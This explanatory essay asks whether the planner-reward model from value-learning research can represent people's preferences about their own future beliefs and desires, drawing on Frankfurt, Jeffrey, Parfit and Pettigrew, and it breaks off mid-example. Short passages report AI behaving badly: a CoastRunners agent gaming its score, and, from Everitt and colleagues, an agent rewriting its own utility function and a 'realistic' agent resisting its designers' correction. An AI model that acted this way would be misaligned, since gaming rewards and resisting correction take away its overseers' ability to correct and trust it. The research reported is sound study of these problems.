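# Preferences about one's own future beliefs and desires, and whether the planner-reward model can represent them

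## The question and the planner-reward model

People have preferences about their own future beliefs and desires. For example, a religious believer may want to go on believing. The planner-reward model, which comes from research on inferring human values from behaviour, describes a person by what they value and how they turn those values into action. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proposed the model, wrote in *preferences over non rewards* that it does not seem to capture a case like the believer's easily.

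### Belief, desire and expected utility

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. The word implies neither faith nor doubt. The belief that God exists counts, and so does the belief that one has a head, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Formal theories often replace this yes-or-no attitude with a degree of belief, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts on a scale from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

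Desire is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If Nora desires tea, she will tend to make herself a cup. Rival accounts tie desire to pleasure, or to a thing's appearing good. The action-based account already includes belief, since Nora will go to the shop instead of the kettle if she thinks the tea tin is empty.

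Beliefs and desires also differ in that a belief is true or false depending on how things are, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on how things turn out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* draws this contrast. The believer's wish is a desire about a belief, so it is satisfied if she still believes in ten years, whether or not her god exists.

A preference is a comparison in which a person prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes it from a desire, which can concern a single thing, and from the claim that X is objectively better than Y.

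Expected utility theory puts belief and preference together in numbers. Each possible outcome gets a utility, a number for how much the person prefers it, and each act gets a score:

EU(A) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o, given A) × U(o)

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the person performs the act. Under the theory, the person should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, staying dry without it has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. The walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the outcome is the same whatever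 the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

Now suppose the walker thinks the chance of rain is only 0.2. Leaving the umbrella scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the walker leaves it at home. The behaviour has changed because a belief changed, while the walker's utilities are the same as before and the weather may be too. An observer who sees the walker set out without an umbrella cannot tell from that alone whether the walker expects sunshine or does not mind getting wet.

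### The parts of the model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, begin with a world that has no values in it. They call it an MDP/R, a Markov decision process without a reward function, and it has four parts:

- a set of states S, each a full description of the situation at one moment, as the model draws it;
- a finite set of actions A;
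- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
- a starting state ŝ.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person reached that state. The format can still represent dependence on the past, because a modeller can include the whole history in the state.

A separate function, the reward function R, takes a state and an action and returns a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values taking that action in that state. The bounds are a convenience. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the person's preferences, so a modeller can shrink any finite scale to fit.

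A person's policy π takes a state and returns an action. It covers every state, including those the person will never be in, so it contains everything an observer could learn from watching the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the map from reward functions to policies the planner, p. It "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". The model represents a person as a pair (p, R), where R is their reward function and p(R) is their policy. Any pair with p(R) = π is a decomposition of the policy π.

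### One reward function, several planners

This example simplifies one from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). A walker at a fork wants dinner. The short road passes a donut store after two steps and reaches a vegetarian café after four. The long road begins with a slight climb, avoids the store and reaches the café after five steps. The reward function gives 0.9 to eating at the café, 0.4 to eating at the donut store, −0.01 to starting the climb and 0 to everything else.

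A rational planner returns the policy with the highest total reward. Dinner at the café is worth 0.9 by the short road and 0.89 by the long one, and donuts are worth 0.4. So a rational walker takes the short road, passes the donut store and eats at the café.

The biased planner discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + d. Psychologists and economists use curves of this shape to model temptation, because people who discount this way change their minds as a reward gets close. In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

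At the fork, this planner values the café at 0.9/5 = 0.18 by the short road and 0.9/6 − 0.01 = 0.14 by the long one, and the donuts at 0.4/3, about 0.13. So the walker takes the short road, intending to eat at the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth their full 0.4 and the café, two steps away, is worth 0.9/3 = 0.3, so the walker goes in. Evans and colleagues call such an agent naive, because it plans as if its future self will weigh things the way it does now. They name their naive walker Alice.

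The other walker, Beth, has similar preferences and the same discounting, but she predicts her own choices correctly. She knows that if she gets to the door she will go in. She therefore expects the short road to lead to donuts, worth 0.13 from where she stands, and takes the long road, worth 0.14.

| Planner | At the fork | At the store's door | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | short road | walk on | café |
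| Hyperbolic, naive (Alice) | short road | go in | donuts |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated (Beth) | long road | go in | café |

All three walkers have the same R. Beth never reaches the door of the store, but her policy still has an entry for it, which is to go in.

A planner specifies what a person would do under every reward function they might have had, not just the policy for one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann define a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Here it produces exactly Alice's behaviour, choosing 0 over −0.01 at the fork and 0.4 over 0 at the door. But if donuts were worth only 0.2, a greedy walker would still go in, while Alice would walk on. She still values the café at 0.3 when she is at the door.

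### Where a false belief goes

Suppose the café has closed for the night and the walker does not know it. The transition function T describes the world as it is, so the road past the store leads to a locked door. R still correctly assigns 0.9 to a meal at the open café, since the walker would value one. Neither T nor R can represent the walker's belief that the café is open.

That leaves the planner, which can be defined as rational in every respect except that it uses the wrong transition function. It finds the best policy for R under T′, in which the café is open, and the walker then follows that policy in the real world, where T holds. The walker passes up donuts worth 0.4 and ends up with nothing. With the same R, a rational planner that used T would have sent the walker into the store.

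Degrees of belief are also part of the planner. If the walker puts the chance that the café is open at c, then going on is worth 0.9 × c, and an otherwise rational planner walks past the store only when c is above 4/9. Two people who differ only in c have the same reward function but different planners.

R covers only what the person values, so everything else that shapes behaviour, including beliefs, has to go into the planner p. Armstrong and Mindermann accordingly list false beliefs, along with forgetfulness and limited planning, as products of limited cognitive capacity. True beliefs also go into the planner, but they are harder to notice there because they cause no mistakes.

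Other models divide an agent into different parts. Expected utility theory has one function for probabilities and another for utilities. Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five components: a utility function, a probability distribution for its beliefs, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a discount rate, and an amount of random noise. In the planner-reward model, the utility function becomes R and the other four become part of p. Keeping belief separate let Evans and colleagues consider another explanation of Beth's detour. Their version of the town also has a noodle shop, and Beth may like noodles and not know that the shop is closed. Her route is good evidence that she values noodles highly if she was confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

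The believer's faith, then, is part of her planner, p. She values keeping it, so that preference belongs in R, but it is a preference about a feature of p.

### Inferring values from behaviour

The model came out of the difficulty of writing reward functions for AI systems. Designers often write them by hand and sometimes get them wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a learning system that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. For many tasks, nobody knows what reward function to write.

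An alternative is to infer a reward function from people's behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A machine could instead copy what people do, but then it would have no basis for doing better than they do, or for handling situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

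The method has worked at scale in Google Maps, where engineers used it to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) call this the largest published real-world application they know of. They state that the approach assumes people's choices maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to.

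People don't always choose optimally, so most researchers add noise to the assumption that they do. Usually, the probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its value, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. This accounts for occasional slips but deals badly with repeated mistakes in the same direction, because an observer who expects only random error will take them for a preference. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

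Evans and colleagues tested the point on a walker who chose donuts on two evenings out of three. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts and treated the third evening as noise. Their model, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, which is not much better than even but favours the opposite conclusion. They also showed routes like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people, who had already seen the walker favour the café on earlier evenings. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or took steps to avoid it.

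The drawback of this approach is that the researcher must know beforehand which biases to look for. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) by having a neural network learn the planner from data. They had some success when they kept the learned planner close to an optimal one, though only on simple simulated problems with no real people.

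Armstrong and Mindermann wanted a framework general enough for any person, with any mixture of rationality and error, and knew of none. They therefore let the planner, p, be any function from reward functions to policies. The observer must find both p and the reward function, R, whereas earlier work had fixed most of p in advance. They then proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which pair is correct.

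## Desires about one's own desires

The smoker whom Evans and colleagues described wishes to quit. The smoker may also wish to be rid of the craving, which is a wish about a desire rather than about cigarettes. Quitting does not necessarily satisfy this second wish, since someone who stopped a year ago may still long for a cigarette every evening.

### Frankfurt's addicts

The usual vocabulary for desires about one's own desires comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so a person can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing it, or while wanting something else more. He reserves "will" for a desire that moves the person to act, or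 would if they acted.

"Wanting to want" something can mean wanting only to feel a desire for it, or wanting that desire to lead one to act. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to desire the drug. He wants to feel some desire to take it but does not want to take it, and he may sensibly make sure that he can't. Giving him the drug now might not satisfy any desire he has.

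More often, a person who wants to have a desire also wants to act on it. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular first-order desire to be one's will. His example is a man who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. This man must already have some desire to concentrate, whereas the physician need not want the drug at all.

Frankfurt then compares addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. He tries everything to resist, but fails. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls any creature a wanton if it has first-order desires but no second-order volitions, which includes all very young children and all nonhuman animals. A wanton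 can still reason, and may plan carefully how to get the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade.

An observer who saw only the drug-taking could not tell these addicts apart, but each addict's policy also includes what he would do if a doctor offered a cure for the craving. The unwilling addict would accept it and the willing addict would refuse. The wanton could do either, depending on which of his first-order desires was stronger that day, so accepting a cure does not prove that someone has a second-order volition.

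### Attitudes that look similar

A prediction about one's desires is a belief, and it can change behaviour without any second-order preference. Beth, the sophisticated walker, takes the long road because she expects to give in at the donut store. She avoids the store as she would avoid a flooded bridge, because going that way would keep her from a better dinner. Her reward function assigns numbers only to meals and the climb, not to her desires, so she could make this choice and still be quite content to like donuts.

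A conflict between two first-order desires isn't a second-order preference either. Someone with a concert ticket and a dinner invitation for the same evening can satisfy only one desire, but may be glad to have both. The unwilling addict has a conflict of this kind too, but he also has a preference about how it ends.

Wanting a desire for its useful effects is harder to separate from wanting it for its own sake. The physician wants the craving in order to understand his patients, so his wish is a second-order preference, but an instrumental one. If a book could teach him as much about them, he would no longer have a reason to want the craving. Similarly, a smoker might want the craving gone only because it is unpleasant or leads to lung disease. A final second-order preference would remain without such reasons. For example, a person might want to be free of envy even if it never hurt or affected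 anything they did.

In the planner-reward model, the physician's reward function R can depend only on his patients' health, with the craving as a means to it. R needs to assign value to the desire itself only if the second-order preference is final.

### Jeffrey's ranking of preferences

Frankfurt did not use mathematics. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Jeffrey's "Preferences among Preferences" (1974) applied that theory to preferences about preferences.

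Jeffrey's version differs from others in what a person ranks. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, people rank acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state of nature. Jeffrey explains in *Frameworks for preference* (1974) that he and Bolker chose propositions instead, each of them roughly a set of possible states of nature. "It will rain tomorrow" is the set of possibilities in which it rains. Because they counted the agent as part of nature, "I take an umbrella" and "I prefer tea to coffee" are also sets of possibilities, since a full description of nature includes people's actions and preferences. A person can therefore rank having a certain preference against other propositions.

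Jeffrey introduced a connective for this, "Pref". It joins two sentences into a longer sentence, as Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains, and the result can stand on either side of another "Pref". If S is smoking and A is abstaining, the smoker's first-order preference is S Pref A. The wish to have the opposite preference is:

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

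The theory gives each proposition a number, its desirability:

des(X) = sum over all possibilities w in which X is true of P(w, given X) × U(w)

A proposition's desirability is the same kind of weighted average as the expected utility of an act, but it is defined for any proposition, including those the person can't affect, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow. One proposition is preferable to another if it has a higher desirability.

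Suppose a smoker is thinking about next year and has these probabilities and utilities, which are invented for the example:

| Next year the smoker | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.81 | 6 |
| prefers smoking, but abstains | 0.09 | 0 |
| prefers abstaining, and abstains | 0.09 | 10 |
| prefers abstaining, but smokes | 0.01 | 0 |

Smoking has a desirability of 0.81 × 6 / 0.82, or about 5.9. Abstaining has a desirability of 5, because it is as likely to bring a miserable year of craving as a good year without craving. So the smoker prefers smoking to abstaining. But preferring to smoke has a desirability of 0.81 × 6 / 0.9 = 5.4, while preferring to abstain has a desirability of 0.09 × 10 / 0.1 = 9, so the smoker would much rather be someone who prefers to abstain. These preferences are consistent because all four desirabilities come from the same table.

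The result depends on the smoker giving some probability to acting against their preference. If they were certain to do whatever they preferred, the two rows with a "but" would have probability 0. "I smoke" and "I prefer smoking" would then be true in the same possibilities and have the same desirability, so anyone who preferred smoking would also have to prefer preferring it. But a smoker who has tried to quit knows what it is like to abstain while craving a cigarette, and has no reason to give that possibility a probability of 0. This answers a possible objection to Jeffrey's treatment, that a rational person expects to act on their preferences and so should be glad to have them.

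The smoker must also assign a nonzero probability to coming to prefer abstaining, because the formula is undefined for a proposition with probability 0. This is easier for next year's preferences than for current ones.

The numbers do not show whether a preference is final or instrumental. The 10 could stand for a year of good health, or for the satisfaction of no longer wanting to smoke.

### What a second-order preference gives a reason to do

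The philosopher Donald Bruckner does not think the smoker should abstain tonight just because the preference about preferences is the more considered one. In one of his examples, Kara prefers saving now to spending now, but has a second-order preference to prefer spending. If second-order preferences always overrode first-order ones, Kara should spend her money. Bruckner rejects this, and also rejects the milder view that her second-order preference adds some weight to the case for spending. He thinks it matters only to acts that would change or maintain her first-order preferences, and would therefore put it in the same ordering as everything else she wants.

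Suppose a treatment would raise the smoker's chance of preferring to abstain next year from 0.1 to 0.6, without changing how reliably the smoker acts on either preference. Using the values in the smoker's table, next year's expected utility is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.76 without the treatment and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 7.56 with it. The smoker should take the treatment if its drawbacks amount to less than 1.8 units of utility. A single cigarette tonight would get no such adjustment if it had no effect on next year's preferences.

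Changing one preference can force changes in others. Suppose someone ranks wine above tea and tea above water, then decides to rank water above wine. Keeping both old comparisons would make their preferences form a cycle, so they must give up at least one. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) proposes choosing which to give up by ranking the comparisons themselves, an idea similar to one suggested by the economist Amartya Sen. A person who cared more about keeping tea above water would then rank tea first, water second and wine last.

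### Preferring to behave as if one had a preference

Economists often infer attitudes like the smoker's from choices between menus, such as a decision to exclude tempting options. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) instead models how people value the act of choosing. In this model, "preferring a preference" means preferring to behave as if one held it. A person who prefers "preferring coffee to beer" values willingly giving up beer for coffee more than giving up coffee for beer.

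Ji uses an example about housework to distinguish this from a preference about having certain desires. Amy may be upset because the dishes are dirty, which concerns the outcome. She may be upset because her husband chose not to wash them, which concerns his preference in Ji's sense. Or he may wash them willingly and she may still mind that he dislikes doing it, which concerns his desires.

The model scores the act of choosing option x from menu A:

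V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v measures how good each option is according to the preference the person thinks they ought to have. The function r picks one option from the menu as a reference point, and the person judges their choice against it. If the menu has only one option, that option is the reference point and the score is 0, since taking it gives no evidence of what the person prefers.

Suppose an alcoholic gives coffee a v of 3 and beer a v of 1. If the reference point is always the best option on the menu, choosing coffee scores 0 and choosing beer scores −2. Ji calls this attitude pure paternalism, and it allows guilt but not pride. If the reference point is always the worst option, which Ji calls pure libertarianism, coffee scores 2 and beer scores 0, so the alcoholic can feel pride but not guilt.

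The reference point can also depend on how hard the choice is. Ji describes someone who must divide money with a stranger, expects to be selfish, and would be proud to choose a fair split over a selfish one. If a third split gives both people more than either of the others, choosing it is obvious and requires no sacrifice, so the pride may disappear. If v is 5 for the fair split, 1 for the selfish one and 6 for the new one, choosing the fair split from the original menu scores 5 − 1 = 4. When the new split is added, it becomes the reference point, and choosing it scores 6 − 6 = 0. If the person cares enough about the act of choosing, they are better off when the new split is unavailable, even though it is the best outcome.

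Such preferences are hard to observe, because people usually care about outcomes too. In Ji's most direct test, a player sees how each candidate chose in earlier games with other players, then appoints one candidate to divide the money. The player wants only to get as much money as possible, but has to do so by ranking the candidates' preferences.

This version of a second-order preference fits easily into the planner-reward model. If the state includes the menu, V can be part of R. But this version leaves out the smoker's original wish. Someone who resists a craving every evening behaves as if they preferred to abstain, but still wants the craving to go away. To represent that wish, R would need to assign values to states of mind.

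### Why the higher desire should win

In Jeffrey's theory, a second-order preference is one more thing that a person wants. Frankfurt needed it to be more than that, because he used it to explain why the unwilling addict's desire to refrain is more truly his own than the craving is. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The addict might also be a wanton about his second-order desires and not care which of them wins. If a third-order desire has to settle that, a fourth-order desire may be needed to settle the same question about the third, with no obvious place to stop.

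People sometimes side with the lower desire. In an example by the philosopher A. C. W. Bethel, a man wants a Porsche and also wants to be free of such wants. He might conclude that he should get rid of the wish to be free of them, because it is spoiling his fun.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in a passage quoted in *Stanovich on CEV*, suggests that three levels of desire above the first is a realistic limit for most people. But a limit on how much people can keep in mind does not explain why the highest level they reach should have authority over the rest.

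Frankfurt had already seen the problem in 1971. He answered that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work has decided that no further question about that want remains, at any higher order. Watson found this arbitrary, and added that if commitment is what counts, a person can commit directly to a course of action, which makes the higher orders unnecessary.

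Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex has value but celibacy has more, so he gives something up. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and in his own view he loses nothing. Watson argues that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should move them. Once they judge an act worth doing, they also have reason to want to be moved by the desire to do it. This second-order volition results from the judgement and gets its authority from it.

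David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. The unwilling addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so he does not value it. This seems right, and it does not require a separate faculty of judgement. Frankfurt's physician is a difficulty because he wants to want the drug but does not value it. Counting only final second-order desires would exclude him, but would still leave Watson's question of why wanting to want something should amount to thinking it good.

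### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) follows his attempts to improve it. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compared the person who stops asking about higher desires to someone checking a sum. They could always add up the figures again, but if the results agree and they have no reason to expect a different one, stopping is not arbitrary. The comparison helps with the regress but less with authority, because a sum has a correct answer that a careful person will tend to find, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent is when someone examines their own desires.

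Frankfurt changed the account again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), where he appealed to satisfaction, meaning the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. This stops the regress because the absence of a wish to change doesn't need the support of a further wish. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak and fits badly with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. An addict who has stopped struggling out of exhaustion might be satisfied in this sense.

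Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, seems willing to accept something like this. He allows that people can identify with their desires in "weary resignation" as well as with approval. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise explain his idea of identification as acceptance, which does not require thinking a desire good. For Frankfurt, a person is wholehearted when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by and no higher-order desire conflicts with it. This describes an undivided person, but it does not answer Watson's question of whether the higher desire deserves to win when a person is divided.

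It is also unclear whether people should try to push desires away. Peeters cites the philosopher David Velleman's reading of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. According to Velleman, the effort to disown the hatred made him ill, not the mixed feelings themselves. That effort resembles the separation of desires that Frankfurt recommended.

Disowned desires matter to anyone who wants to write down a person's reward function. Frankfurt imagines being seized by a sudden desire to kill a son he loves. He denies that the desire gives him even a weak reason that stronger reasons outweigh, and says it has no place at all among his priorities. A modeller who agreed would give the desire no weight in R, and would have to put any effect it had on his behaviour into the planner, p. A modeller who thought that every desire counts for something would give it a small weight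 in R, and could still predict the same behaviour.

Frankfurt also uses second-order desires to explain what it is to care about something. A person may idly want to flick away a crumb and be willing to act on the desire, but they do not care about flicking it if losing the desire would make no difference to them. Someone who cares about a goal wants to go on wanting it, at least until they reach it, and is disposed to renew the desire if it starts to fade.

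## Wanting one's future desires to stay or to change

Frankfurt pointed out that people who care about a goal want to keep wanting it. This is easiest to see in someone who expects to stop wanting it.

### The Russian nobleman and Ulysses

The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever asks for it. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), he tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". She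 promises, and in middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses takes a similar precaution against a much shorter change. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He knows that his longing to go to the Sirens will pass and that he will then be glad he was tied up. The Russian can't count on later approving of his own precaution, because his conservative self may live for another forty years, think the matter over calmly, and never agree with what the young man did.

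The ropes and the document each protect an outcome from a future desire, but neither stops the desire from changing. Ulysses still longs to go to the Sirens, and the Russian can still become conservative. The Russian could also try to protect his present desire, for instance by refusing a post at the tsar's court because he expects life there to change his politics. Suppose he could make the document irrevocable, so that the peasants were certain to get the land. If he then stopped minding whether the court changed him, his wish to remain a socialist was instrumental. What he tells his wife suggests the wish is at least partly final.

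### The argument for protecting present desires

There is a general argument that people have an instrumental reason to keep whatever desires they have. People judge a plan by what they want now, but what they do later will depend on what they want then. A future self with different desires will usually do less for what they want now, so they will usually prefer a plan that leaves their desires alone to one that changes them.

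The strength of this reason depends on how much the options differ in value. Ji recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Sören Halldén, in which a patient prefers orange juice to grape juice, grape juice to water, and water to gasoline. Brain surgery will make the patient indifferent either between the two juices or between water and gasoline, and the surgeon asks which preference to save. The patient should save the preference for water over gasoline. Halldén's rule is that the value of preferring x to y is the difference in value between x and y. If the drinks are worth 8, 7, 5 and −100, the preference between the juices is worth 1 and the preference for water over gasoline is worth 105.

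Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals in this way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they defined.

In their model of changing desires, an agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function u gives each history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. The agent scores a plan by its expected total:

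V = E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + ...]

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories up to each coming step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The formula leaves two things open. The agent could judge a future step by its present utility function or by the one it will have by then. It could also expect its future actions to follow its present policy, or the policy it will have after any change to itself. Everitt and colleagues give these names to the combinations they study:

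- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent judges by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on following its present policy.
- A realistic agent judges by its present utility function, and expects its future self to act on whatever utility function it then has.

Suppose the Russian has not signed any document and is deciding whether to take the post at court, which is certain to make him a conservative. As a socialist, he gives a utility of 0.8 to the peasants having the land and 0 to keeping it. As a conservative, he would give 0.2 to the peasants having it and 1 to keeping it. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

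| The Russian as | Value of going to court | Value of staying away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | 1 | 0.8 | court |
| ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | either |
| realistic | 0 | 0.8 | stay away |

The hedonistic Russian looks forward to being a contented landowner. The ignorant one thinks he will give the land away even if his politics change. Only the realistic one both sees that he will keep the land after he comes back from court and counts this as a loss.

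Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything, since its total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. In their example, a chess-playing program finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function in this way, after which it has no reason to win. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident. Finally, they prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change into versions of itself that act just as well by its original utility function. This guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches.

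By assumption, a utility function in the model can depend on what the agent does and observes, but not on which utility functions it has had. An agent in the model therefore cannot want to keep its desires for their own sake. If the realistic Russian had an irrevocable document, going to court and staying away would both be worth 0.8, so he would not care whether he remained a socialist, whereas Parfit's Russian apparently would care.

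In the planner-reward model, the realistic Russian's reward function R need only cover the land, and his foresight belongs to the planner, p. But a policy covers his whole life, which includes both signing the document and later trying to revoke it. A rational planner with a single reward function would not normally do both. So p must produce one of them as an error, either the attempt to revoke, if R contains the young man's values, or the signing, if R contains the older man's.

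### When people want to change

The instrumental argument applies to bad desires as well as good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. People sometimes welcome corrections to their desires. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and considers joking with friends a waste of time. Giang would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure he would come to if he spent more time with her.

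A realistic agent with Giang's views about jokes would avoid Gail, because seeing her would lead him to spend some of his later evenings in ways he now thinks wasteful. Giang has a reason to see her only because he also has a preference about his own values. That preference can't be instrumental to his seriousness, because acting on it would make him less serious. It could serve another goal, such as being better company, but if he simply thinks that Gail's way of being is better, the preference is final. He has this preference now, so he can act on it without giving any weight to what he will want later.

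### Giving weight to future desires

The Russian does not want to become a conservative. Whether he should give any weight to his future conservative desires depends on whether future desires count even when a person doesn't now want to have them.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a reason someone will have later is already a reason for them now. A traveller who will need Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today, whether or not they feel like it. Ignoring that reason would mean treating the present as more than one time among others. This is persuasive about Italian because nothing the traveller now values counts against learning it. But the Russian's present and future reasons conflict, and if both apply at all times, their timelessness does not settle which is stronger. He may also deny that the future reason is a good one, because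 a socialist thinks conservatism is mistaken, whereas someone who expects to lose their taste for travel does not think that about their later taste.

A review in The New York Review of Books describes two theories of rational choice that Parfit compared. On the self-interest theory, each person should act so that their life as a whole goes as well as possible. On the present-aim theory, they should do what best achieves their current aims, rather than goals they may have later. Signing the document is clearly rational for the Russian on the present-aim theory, but on the self-interest theory, whether it is rational depends on how many years he will spend regretting it.

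Parfit thought that some of a person's future selves have a stronger claim than others. The abstract of *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes his view that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. When few psychological connections remain, an earlier self's commitments bind the later one less. So the middle-aged Russian may not be much bound by the young man's plans. But his wife made her promise to the young man, and it is not obvious that the older man can release her from it. For this reason, *Parfit and the Russians* discusses the case as one about promising.

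A worry about Parfit's view is that it seems to let a young smoker disregard the old person who will have lung disease. Parfit accepted that this might not be irrational, but suggested that it could be morally wrong, just as harming someone else would be.

Choices that change the chooser's values are harder still. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would meet her present standards but not the higher ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will wish she had. Pettigrew compares her to a person in Krister Bykvist's "Prudence for changing selves" (2006), who would prefer to be unmarried if married and married if unmarried. Bykvist concludes that how someone would have felt about a life they never lead is irrelevant to what is prudent. On this view, Cheragh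 should compare only how she would feel about writing the book if she wrote it with how she would feel about not writing it if she didn't.

However, judging a life by the desires of the person living it brings back the hedonistic agent's problem, since one way to do well by that standard is to acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who wants a child but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived in three months will face no such risk. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and will not wish she had had a different one. She would be glad of either choice afterwards, but this does not seem to make conceiving now any better.

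Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat the choice as a group decision by a person's past, present and future selves. The group's utility for an outcome o is a weighted sum:

U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + ... , where the weights add up to 1

The person then maximises expected utility, using their present beliefs for the probabilities. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests the proposal on Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He now wants to sign, but expects that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

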